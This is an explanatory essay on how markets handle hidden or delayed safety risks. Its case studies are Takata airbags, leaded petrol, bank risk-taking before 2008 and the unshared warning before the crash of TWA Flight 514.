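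Boeing and Volkswagen are also a biased sample, because people remember large companies that survived better than companies that disappeared, such as Takata. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, inflated its airbags with ammonium nitrate, which was cheap but could become unstable with heat and moisture. Some airbags burst and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers. After the largest recall in car industry history, Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and a competitor bought most of its business.

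Even so, Takata had won customers with its cheaper airbag for more than 15 years. In 2016 the New York Times reported that General Motors had asked Takata's Swedish rival Autoliv in the late 1990s to match the price. Autoliv's chemists examined Takata's design and judged the propellant too dangerous. Autoliv refused to match the price and lost the business to Takata.

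## Leaded petrol, where the harm was delayed and fell on the public

Lead from car exhausts harmed far more people than metal from airbags did. Hardly any of them knew, whereas a driver hit by metal from an airbag knows what injured him. Refiners added lead to petrol from 1923, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The additive also poisoned the workers who made it, sometimes within days, and the companies responded by rebuilding or re-equipping their factories in about a year. The two harms are unusually easy to compare because they came from the same firms and the same chemical.

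### A cheap cure for engine knock

An engine gets more work from its fuel if it compresses the petrol and air more before the spark. With the petrol of the 1910s, this caused "knock", a burn so fast that it wasted power and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), assigned a team led by Thomas Midgley to find an additive that would prevent it. On 9 December 1921, the team found that tetraethyl lead prevented knock.

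Petrol needed very little tetraethyl lead. According to Kettering's figures in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the same effect took 40 per cent benzol (a liquid made from coal), 3 per cent iodine or 2 per cent aniline, but only about a thirteenth of 1 per cent tetraethyl lead. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik's *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005), a history severely critical of the companies. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

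Lead was already a well-known poison, and scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote to warn Kettering and Midgley. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, asked whether the companies had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. One of the Surgeon General's officials had proposed experiments that autumn. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that the director who would have run them objected, writing that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the additive was dangerous. Ordinary use can quickly reveal a fast-acting poison, but the harm from leaded petrol was delayed.

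### The poisoned workers

Sales of leaded petrol began in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. The following year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. Du Pont, a chemical company that owned part of GM, had been manufacturing it. Workers breathed in the vapour and absorbed the liquid through their skin. By the autumn of 1924 seven men had died at GM's plant in Dayton and Du Pont's in southern New Jersey, but nobody outside the partnership had connected the deaths.

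In September Du Pont engineers visited a plant that Standard Oil was opening at Bayway, New Jersey, and judged its precautions "grossly inadequate". In the last week of October five of the 49 men there died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Standard Oil repeated the accident even though it was Du Pont's partner in the business and had strong commercial reasons to learn from the earlier deaths.

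The deaths made front pages around the world. New Jersey closed the plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded petrol. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

The companies did change how they made the additive. Du Pont, which had also had deaths at a new plant, closed the plant, corrected the ventilation and reopened it in March 1925. It reported no symptoms among the workers in the weeks that followed. At Dayton, GM installed automatic machinery and strong ventilation, gave the men masks and stopped handling the additive in small containers. Robert Kehoe, the doctor GM had called in, counted 18 cases of poisoning among about 100 men after August 1924, some very mild, and no deaths. These are the companies'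 own accounts, and Du Pont's covers less than two months of production.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, explained in 1925 how such improvements come about. Hat makers in Danbury, Connecticut, had suffered from mercury poisoning for years, but ordinary doctors did not recognise it. Once specialists could diagnose it and testify, the state's compensation commissioner made awards, insurers had to pay them, and the cost came back to the manufacturers, who began to improve conditions. This is how liability should work according to the market argument, but each step depends on a doctor connecting an illness to an employer. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anything similar could protect the public, saying that one could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country.

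### The conference of 1925 and the return to sale

Henderson and Hamilton were speaking at the Surgeon General's conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Ethyl had already suspended sales. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference, but in the US Public Health Service transcript a delegate objects that the meeting can hardly stop sales that have already stopped.

Ethyl's side had a serious case. Its representative Frank Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make each gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further, at a time when many experts expected American oil to run short. Thousands of filling stations had sold leaded petrol for up to 27 months, and nobody could name a member of the public it had poisoned. The president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in city health statistics to justify a ban. Henderson answered that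 the lack of reports was weak evidence of safety, because not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a slight case of lead poisoning.

The conference asked for an expert committee, which had seven months to do its work. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including 77 who drove vehicles on leaded petrol and 57 who worked in garages or filling stations that handled it. It compared them with 57 men in similar jobs who used unleaded petrol, and with 61 factory workers exposed to lead dust. All were adults, and none of the drivers had used leaded petrol for more than about two years. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* notes that doctors had no test for lead in blood, and did not recognise the speckled blood cells they found in many of the men as a warning. The committee judged exposure in the street from an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead stayed inside the engine.

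In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, and leaded petrol went back on sale that year. The committee knew how little it had tested. It warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not, and American policy rested on a provisional finding about 252 men for almost half a century. It is hard to blame the committee for missing an injury that nobody could yet measure. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* gives 1979 as the date of the first convincing evidence that low exposure reduces children's IQ.

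### Why safer fuels did not win

Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to prevent engine knock. Kovarik shows from company papers that Midgley and Kettering knew of others. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also prevented knock, and in an internal memo he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethanol performed as well as leaded petrol, and drivers in two dozen other countries were using alcohol fuels. Standard Oil sold a benzol blend around Baltimore and Washington, and Howard privately rated it at least equal to leaded petrol in preventing knock.

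Lead nevertheless had the advantage that much less of it was needed. Treating the 12 billion gallons of petrol that Americans were about to burn in 1925 would have taken about 9 million gallons of tetraethyl lead, or at least 1.2 billion gallons of ethanol, many times what American distilleries then produced. Lead also suited GM better because the company could patent the use of tetraethyl lead, whereas any farmer with a still could make ethanol.

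Competitors sold petrol without lead. Sun Oil refined a high-octane fuel that did not need lead, a British company sold an alcohol blend called Discol from the 1930s to the 1960s, and Amoco offered an unleaded premium in the eastern United States for decades. None of them could charge much for sparing the public from lead, and calling leaded petrol dangerous was risky. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered one refiner, Cushing, to stop disparaging it in advertisements. By then about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and carmakers were designing engines for leaded fuel.

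A driver who chose leaded petrol immediately got more power for very little money, while the exhaust went into air that everyone breathed. In 1973, an American car burning 700 gallons a year used about 1.5 kilograms of the roughly 200,000 tons of lead used in petrol nationally. A mother who switched to unleaded fuel would have reduced that total by less than a hundred-millionth. She could not see or smell the lead, and had no reason to think it was affecting her children.

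The victims also had little hope of suing successfully. They could easily identify the maker, because almost all the additive came from one company for its first 25 years, but it was hard to prove that petrol had harmed a particular child. That child might also have swallowed lead from paint, water pipes or food cans, and the only symptom might be a slightly lower test score. The delay helped the seller just as much, because a loss of profit fifty years away deters almost nobody. GM and Standard Oil avoided even that distant loss by selling Ethyl to a much smaller Virginia paper company in 1962, three years before the first serious scientific attack on the product.

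### Who paid for the research

The harm stayed hidden for fifty years partly because the seller controlled the research into it. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl obtained the right to approve them. The bureau avoided the word "lead" in its internal letters in case they leaked. It published reassuring results the day after the last Bayway victim died. Hamilton and other critics objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

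After 1926 most of the research came from Kehoe, who was at once Ethyl's medical director, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and head of a laboratory named after Kettering. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below a threshold. His studies of volunteers put that threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these figures for decades. The current American reference level for children is 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

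Kehoe's measurements may have been honest. He looked for symptoms that a doctor could see in a healthy adult, and at those levels he often found none. But few independent scientists were looking for other kinds of harm. The firm with the most at stake produced nearly all of the evidence, and no competitor or customer had enough to gain by paying for independent research.

Researchers who raised concerns about lead met resistance. When Randolph Byers reported in 1943 that children who had recovered from lead poisoning later had behaviour problems, the lead industry offered him research money and then threatened to sue. The chemist Clair Patterson lost research funding in the 1960s, and Caltech board members from the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. In 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a misconduct inquiry into the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, but the inquiry vindicated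 his methods.

### What Patterson and Needleman found

Patterson was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites when he found that lead from the air, his equipment and even his own hair was contaminating his samples. He built an extremely clean laboratory, and realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times as much lead as it would naturally. Ice cores and ocean sediments later confirmed a huge increase, and in Greenland ice the increase was steepest after 1940. If he was right, Kehoe's comparisons could not show that ordinary exposure was safe, because there were no unexposed people left to compare with.

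Needleman measured the lead's effect on children. Blood tests show only recent exposure, so he and his colleagues collected the milk teeth of more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. From the children with the most and the least lead, they excluded those with other possible causes of poor performance, then tested 58 high-lead and 100 low-lead children. None had obvious lead poisoning. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's IQ, the high-lead children scored about 4.5 IQ points lower on average. Teachers who did not know the results rated children as more distractible the more lead their teeth contained.

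No parent would notice a 4.5-point drop in one child's IQ, but the same drop across a population roughly doubles the share of people with an IQ below 70, from about 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The study could not show how much of the lead came from petrol, and observational studies may always miss some difference between families. Still, its main result has held up well. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* cites a 1990 analysis that pooled twelve later studies and also found impaired thinking at blood lead levels once considered safe.

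McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) made the largest estimate of the damage in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood results for 11,616 children aged one to five from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For earlier years, which had no national survey, they estimated blood lead levels from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used each year. They then applied the IQ losses found in a pooled set of international studies. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, 5.9 points on average. The total includes the effects of lead from paint and other sources, and the figure for people born between 1966 and 1970 is less precise than it looks because it relies on estimated blood lead levels.

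### How lead left petrol

American refiners began to sell unleaded petrol widely in the mid-1970s, mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters. The converter was GM's preferred way to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90 per cent. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separately ordered refiners to cut the lead in all their petrol in stages, to protect health. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act before it had proof of actual harm.

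Drivers did not speed up the change. Leaded petrol was a few cents cheaper, and by the early 1980s more than one in ten owners of cars with converters were illegally using it. The EPA's 1985 study *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* compared the cost of a much tighter limit with the gains. These are its estimates for 1986, the first full year.

| Effect of the tighter limit | Million dollars, at 1983 prices |
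|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less damage from other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Fewer illnesses and deaths from high blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |

The agency did not rely on the evidence about blood pressure, which was new. Even without it, the benefits were about three times the cost. Lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, so drivers alone stood to save $1.1 billion, nearly twice the extra cost of refining. Most of them evidently compared prices at the pump and did not connect the fuel with later repair bills. Buyers were neglecting a cost to themselves as well as the harm to other people.

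The agency did use a market to cut the remaining lead, letting refineries trade the right to use it from late 1982. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams a gallon and two refineries produce equal amounts. A modern one that needs only 0.6 grams earns a credit of 0.5 grams on each gallon, which it can sell to an older one that still needs 1.6 grams. Total lead is the same as if both had used 1.1 grams, but the refinery that can cut lead more cheaply makes more of the cuts. From 1985 refiners could also save credits for later, which the agency expected to reduce their costs by more than $200 million. The limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. More than half of refineries took part at the scheme's height, and firms that diluted leaded petrol with ethanol could also earn credits.

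For sixty years, the same refiners had had little reason to use less lead. Once the government limited the total amount, they could earn money by using less, and they quickly found the cheapest ways to do so. Average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

Other countries also used regulation to phase out leaded petrol. The European Union banned most leaded petrol in 2000, and so did China, after a trial in Shanghai. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year of the first restrictions in 1997. The drop was so fast that other changes may have contributed.

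Makers of the lead additive kept selling it wherever it was legal. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Some of the Iraqi bribes were meant to ensure that a rival, lead-free additive failed its official test. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

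## Banks before 2008, where risk-taking paid until the crash

Unlike leaded petrol, which did a little harm every day for decades, risky lending may do none for years and then ruin a bank and many of its creditors within weeks. Until then, the bank reports higher profits than a careful competitor and can use them to expand. Market selection can therefore favour the more dangerous firm when harm is rare and very large.

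### How reckless firms outgrow careful ones

Suppose careful firms and reckless firms each start with half of a market. The careful firms grow by 5 per cent a year. The reckless firms save money on precautions and grow by 8 per cent, but each has a 1 per cent chance every year of a disaster that destroys it. If the disasters strike firms independently, about 82 per cent of the reckless firms survive for twenty years. Each survivor has grown to 4.7 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times for each careful firm. Together, the surviving reckless firms hold about 59 per cent of the market.

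Now suppose that a single event, such as a national fall in house prices, would ruin all the reckless firms at once. There is an 82 per cent chance that the event will not happen within twenty years, in which case the reckless firms will hold about 64 per cent at the end of that period.

| Years | Reckless firms still alive, or chance that the common shock has not come | Their market share if disasters are separate | Their market share if the common shock has not come |
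|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 57% |
| 20 | 82% | 59% | 64% |
| 40 | 67% | 67% | 76% |

If p is the yearly chance of ruin, the reckless group gains share on average as long as 1.08 × (1 − p) is greater than 1.05. Competition starts to shrink its share only if p is above 2.8 per cent, or about one disaster every 36 years.

Other firms can learn much more when disasters hit firms separately. About one reckless firm in a hundred then fails each year, so competitors, lenders and insurers have a chance to notice the pattern. With a common shock, no reckless firm fails until they all do. Competition still removes them, after an average of a hundred years, but most of the industry may fail with them. The firms will also be unable to pay for all the harm they cause, so other people will bear much of the loss.

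Alchian expected uncertain firms to copy successful ones, and such copying makes the problem worse. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) points out that managers can observe only the organisations that have survived, which can give them false beliefs about what works. In the example, a surviving reckless firm is about 76 per cent larger than a careful one after twenty years, so a manager who studied the industry's largest companies would be studying the reckless ones.

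### Why investors cannot see the risk in the returns

Investors could stop this by refusing to finance reckless firms, but they would first have to identify which firms are reckless. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that past returns are not enough to do this. They studied hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their trades secret. The manager typically takes 2 per cent of the fund each year plus 20 per cent of any return above a benchmark.

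Their proof shows how a manager with no skill can imitate a brilliant one. Suppose he has $100 million and wants to beat the benchmark by 10 per cent this year. He sells 110 million contracts at about 9 cents each, which brings in $10 million. Each contract pays the buyer $1 if some unlikely event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices. The fund now has $110 million, just enough to pay every buyer. Investors see a 10 per cent gain unless the event happens, in which case the fund loses everything.

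At a fair price of 9 cents, the chance of the event is no more than about 9 per cent, so the trick works with a probability of at least 1/1.1. More generally, a manager who wants to multiply the benchmark return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on can do it with a probability of at least

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The imitator's chance of beating the benchmark by 10 per cent every year for ten years is therefore at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6 per cent. He doesn't need to know how a skilled manager gets such returns. With a $100 million fund and a safe interest rate of 5 per cent, a skilled manager would earn over $80 million in fees over the ten years. The imitator would earn more than $40 million on average, while adding nothing for his investors.

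Changing how managers are paid does not solve the problem. An imitator who had to wait ten years for his performance bonus would receive about $43 million if the fund survived. Allowing for the chance of a crash, he would receive almost $17 million on average, plus the yearly management fee. Making him invest his own money in the fund wouldn't change the ratio of his earnings to a skilled manager's. A large enough fine for failure would deter him, but it would also deter skilled managers, who would have to set aside money they could invest more profitably themselves. The version published in 2010, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses won't end the manipulation unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

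Foster and Young note that a manager may sincerely believe he has outsmarted the market, and his investors will lose just as much as if he had been dishonest.

Unlike hedge funds, banks publish accounts and have supervisors, but many of them made money before 2008 in much the same way. The American insurer AIG collected fees for years for guaranteeing mortgage securities against default. In 2008 it could not meet its obligations, and the government eventually committed about $182 billion to support it. Supervisors have an advantage over investors who see only a bank's profits, because they can inspect its loans. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) finds that supervisors predict near-term failures with high accuracy. But warnings that late cannot prevent the lending that ruined the bank.

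### Mortgages that lenders did not keep

A mortgage lender that keeps its loans eventually finds out which borrowers cannot pay. By the early 2000s, many American lenders were selling their loans within months. In securitisation, a bank buys thousands of loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The original lender is paid when it sells the loans, and most of the later losses fall on investors who never met the borrowers.

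Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the terms of the loan, but not what a loan officer might learn by asking questions, such as whether the borrower's stated income was plausible. Asking those questions cost money, and a lender that planned to sell the loan gained little from the answers.

It is hard to prove that this made lenders careless, because the loans they sold may have differed from those they kept. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, avoided this problem by using a rule of thumb in the market for subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records). Loans to borrowers with a credit score of 620 or more were easier to sell than loans to those just below. A borrower with a score of 621 should be about as safe as one with 619, or slightly safer. If lenders had screened both groups equally well, loans just above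 the 620 threshold would have defaulted no more often than those just below it.

Loans that lenders could easily sell defaulted more often than loans that were harder to sell. Keys and colleagues put the difference at around 20 per cent in a 2008 version of their paper, and at 10 to 25 per cent in the published version. The difference appeared only in loans where a lender's own enquiries mattered, mainly those where borrowers had provided little paperwork. One would expect this pattern if lenders had stopped asking questions about loans they could easily sell.

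Other economists have suggested that lenders chose the cut-off of 620 themselves. Extra checks are worth their cost only for riskier applicants, so a lender might do fewer of them above a certain score even if it kept every loan. The jump in defaults would then be weak evidence about the effect of securitisation. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) examined loans that banks had kept as well as those they had sold, in both the prime and subprime markets. It still found that securitisation affected screening of subprime loans with little paperwork, both through the share of loans sold and through how quickly lenders could sell them. The evidence for careless screening is therefore fairly good, but only for these loans.

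Investors relied on credit rating agencies to judge risks they could not see themselves. The banks that issued the securities paid the agencies, and could ask several for an opinion before hiring the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006, 83 per cent were later downgraded. Moody's competitor Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both are still among the three agencies that produce most of the world's ratings, and issuers still pay them.

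### What happened to those who held back

Property appraisers judged whether a house was worth the price on the mortgage application. Between 2000 and 2007, about 11,000 of them signed a petition complaining that lenders blacklisted honest appraisers and hired those who would give the valuations the lenders wanted. Refusing to inflate a valuation protected the eventual investor in the mortgage, but it could lose the appraiser work because lenders chose whom to hire.

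Wells Fargo, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, refused to offer option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. John Stumpf, its president at the time, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the bank lost revenue and loan volume as a result. Wachovia, a rival, bought a lender that specialized in these loans in 2006. By October 2008, Wachovia was close to collapse, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy it for about $15 billion.

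Wells Fargo benefited from its restraint, though it was not especially cautious. It also made subprime loans, and it took $25 billion of government capital in 2008, as several other large banks did. A smaller lender might not have been able to give up business for years before it was proved right.

The market also removed many of the most reckless lenders. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, went bankrupt in April 2007, and Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, had to sell itself to Bank of America the following year. By then, investors around the world owned the loans these lenders had made. The failures came close together, as in the common-shock version of the example, so other lenders had almost no time to learn from them.

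### Whether banks learned from 1998

Banks had an earlier warning in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and investors rushed to sell anything risky. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily from large banks, lost 44 per cent of its capital in a month, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by the fund's creditors. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called the crisis the worst in fifty years.

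*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011; published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) tested whether the banks that suffered most in 1998 had become safer by 2007. It covered 347 American banks and similar firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. For each one, it compared the fall in its shares from the start of August 1998 to their lowest point that year with their return from July 2007 to December 2008. If the badly hit banks had learned, they should have done better than others the second time.

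Banks whose shares fell further in 1998 also did worse in the 2008 crisis. Each percentage point lost in 1998 went with an additional loss of 0.66 points a year during the crisis. The worst-hit fifth of banks in 1998 had crisis returns almost 23 points a year lower than the least affected fifth, or 17 points lower after adjusting for size, borrowing and other differences. They were also more likely to fail. Overall, 7.5 per cent of the banks failed, and the probability of failure was 5 percentage points higher for a bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) lower.

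The connection between banks' losses in 1998 and their losses in 2007–08 was specific to crises. Share returns in a calm period of 1997 did not predict losses in 2007–08, nor did losses in 1998 predict returns in 2005–06. The connection was about as strong at banks that had replaced their chief executive as at those that had not, so a few chief executives who failed to learn do not explain it.

Fifty-one banks were among the worst-performing third in both crises. In the three years before each crisis they had grown much faster than the others, by 45 per cent before 1998 and 70 per cent before 2007. In 2006 they financed 18 per cent of their liabilities with debt due within a year, compared with 8.5 per cent at other banks, so they had more to replace if lenders stopped lending. Among banks with credit ratings, the worst performers were rated no lower on average than the others.

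Some firms changed after the 1998 crisis. A Goldman Sachs executive who remembered it got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods, and a senior manager at Credit Suisse credited the lessons of 1998 for the bank's relatively good performance. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises. He said in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98", but the firm went bankrupt that September.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge that banks may have learned to buy safer assets, which then did unexpectedly badly. Their evidence that banks did not change is stronger for borrowing and growth than for what the banks bought. They also point out that keeping a risky business may have suited shareholders, if the expected profits in good years were larger than the expected loss from failure. A bank might therefore have understood the 1998 crisis and still decided that the risk of another was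 worth taking.

### Learning from nearby banks

Kim and Miner (2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*. They studied whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks, or savings institutions known as thrifts, had failed or nearly failed. Trouble at local institutions improved a bank's chances of survival more than trouble farther away. Near-failures of other banks helped more than failures did, while failures and near-failures of thrifts had equivalent effects.

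When a bank nearly fails and then recovers, neighbouring banks can learn both what caused the trouble and how the bank got out of it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. But a bank's near-failure is hard to mistake for a success when the bank has publicly had to cut its lending and raise new capital.

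Survival rates may also improve without managers learning anything. Lamers, in *Depositor Discipline and Bank Failures in Local Markets During the Financial Crisis*, found that depositors responded more strongly to risk at their own banks after others nearby had failed, so some of the local effect may come from nervous depositors. That would still support the case for market correction, but the spillover would be reputational rather than informational.

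Banks learn less reliably from their own near-failures. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, followed all American commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998. A small amount of experience recovering from near-failure reduced a bank's later chances of survival, and only a larger amount improved them. They suggest that managers draw the wrong lesson from one or two events. Early success had the same effect. One small Californian bank did so well from lending to new immigrants in its first years that it kept concentrating on them, and a senior manager later described this as a risky strategy.

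Banks could learn from their neighbours in ordinary times and still repeat the losses of 1998, partly because they had fewer examples of a nationwide crisis to learn from. More than 1,600 American banks failed or needed official help between 1980 and 1994, often because of local property, farm or oil loans, so a new bank could compare many examples from places like its own. A crisis that cuts off short-term borrowing across the country may come only once in a decade, and a bank hit in 1998 had only one episode to learn from.

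The lessons also differed in cost. Refusing a type of loan that has just ruined a nearby bank may save money within a year or two, but growing more slowly and borrowing for longer terms would have reduced profits every year from 1999 to 2006. Kim and Miner measured whether individual banks survived, mostly when banks failed one at a time, whereas Fahlenbrach and colleagues measured losses when many banks were in trouble together. A bank can get better at avoiding bad local loans and still be just as exposed to a national panic.

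### Deposit insurance and expected bailouts

Defenders of markets can reply, with good reason, that banking before 2008 was not much of a free market. The government guaranteed most deposits, so depositors had little reason to care what their bank did with the money. Large creditors could expect a rescue too, especially if many banks got into trouble together. In emerging markets in the 1990s, governments were less likely to close a failing bank when the country's other banks were also weak. A bank that expects such treatment has a reason to take the same risks as other banks.

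In the example of careful and reckless firms, suppose a reckless firm borrows $9 for every dollar of its own, has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year, and would lose its creditors a fifth of their money if ruined. Creditors who understood the risk and had no guarantee would charge about 0.2 percentage points more interest. On $9 of debt, that adds 1.8 cents a year for each dollar the owners have invested, which would cut the firm's growth from 8 per cent to about 6.2 per cent. After allowing for failures, the reckless group would grow only slightly faster than the careful one, and would hold about 51 per cent of the market after twenty years instead of 59 per cent.

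So a guarantee could explain almost all of the reckless firms' advantage, if creditors would otherwise have seen the danger. Foster and Young's proof gives a reason to doubt that they would have, because the imitators it describes need no government support, only investors who judge them by their returns.

If guarantees were the main cause, risk-taking should have been worst where guarantees were strongest. Some evidence fits this. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggested that lightly regulated lenders may have been more careful because their funding was fragile. But some lenders without insured deposits, including New Century, made so many bad loans that they failed. New Century is only partial evidence against the guarantee explanation, because it borrowed from large banks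 that may have expected to be rescued.

Comparing banks by size gives less support to the bailout explanation. In the study of 1998, losses predicted later losses only among the larger half of banks, but half of all the banks had less than $2 billion in assets, so many in the larger half were far from too big to fail. The effect was no stronger among banks with more than $50 billion, which had the best reason to expect a rescue. Small banks also failed in large numbers. *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) puts their failure rate at 7.6 per cent in the crisis of the late 1980s and 5.7 per cent in the later one. Their owners could not count on a bailout, although their depositors were insured.

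The federal government introduced deposit insurance only in the 1930s, so earlier bank failures help to separate its effect from other causes. SouthState, an American bank, summarises research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on about 5,000 bank failures over 160 years. The failed banks typically grew fast, then suffered rising losses and came to depend on expensive funding. Rapid growth followed by failure is therefore much older than deposit insurance, though insurance may have made the growth cheaper to finance.

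Thrifts offer a closer comparison, because some have shareholders and others, called mutuals, do not. Both kinds had the same deposit insurance and followed the same rules. About 5.6 per cent of the smaller thrifts failed between 2007 and 2013, but only 2.3 per cent of the mutuals did. Deposit insurance therefore cannot explain the difference. Mutuals had no shareholders to press for higher profits, and they found it harder to raise outside capital, which limited their opportunity to grow quickly.

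## The missed warnings before TWA Flight 514 and Three Mile Island

In two American accidents of the 1970s, the people at the controls faced a problem that another company had already survived, but nobody had told them about it. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia six weeks after a crew from another airline had narrowly missed it. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve failure much like one in Ohio eighteen months earlier. Both industries then set up systems for sharing such warnings, and other industries have since copied them.

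### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington when high winds stopped landings at National Airport, and the crew diverted to Dulles. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach when it was 44 nautical miles out, at 7,000 feet. The captain thought this allowed him to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on the side view of his approach chart. The map on the same chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route over the hills. He noticed that figure and discussed it with his crew, but decided that the clearance let him go lower. The aircraft hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

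The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents but does not regulate airlines. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) attributes the crash of TWA Flight 514 to the crew's decision to descend, and traces that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. The captain believed that a controller watching him on radar would have given him an altitude limit if he needed one, but the controller believed that the pilot was responsible for avoiding high ground.

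Another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach in October. They had descended to 1,800 feet while still about 25 miles from the Dulles radio beacon. They landed safely and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. The accident report does not name their airline, but *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies it as United.

That January, United had started a programme that let its pilots report incidents to the company anonymously and without punishment, and the crew used it. United then contacted FAA staff in the Dulles tower, and its representative understood that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles from the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. United also went through the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It sent every crew a notice explaining that "cleared for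 approach" generally left them on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

United decided it did not need to recommend any change to the FAA. Connell adds in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that nobody informed the other airlines. There was no obvious commercial reason for this. United had already paid to investigate the incident and write the notice, and sending copies to competitors would have cost almost nothing. It had promised not to give outsiders information that could identify its pilots, but the notice contained no names. The FAA, however, had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures near airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people who knew of hazards kept quiet because they feared punishment.

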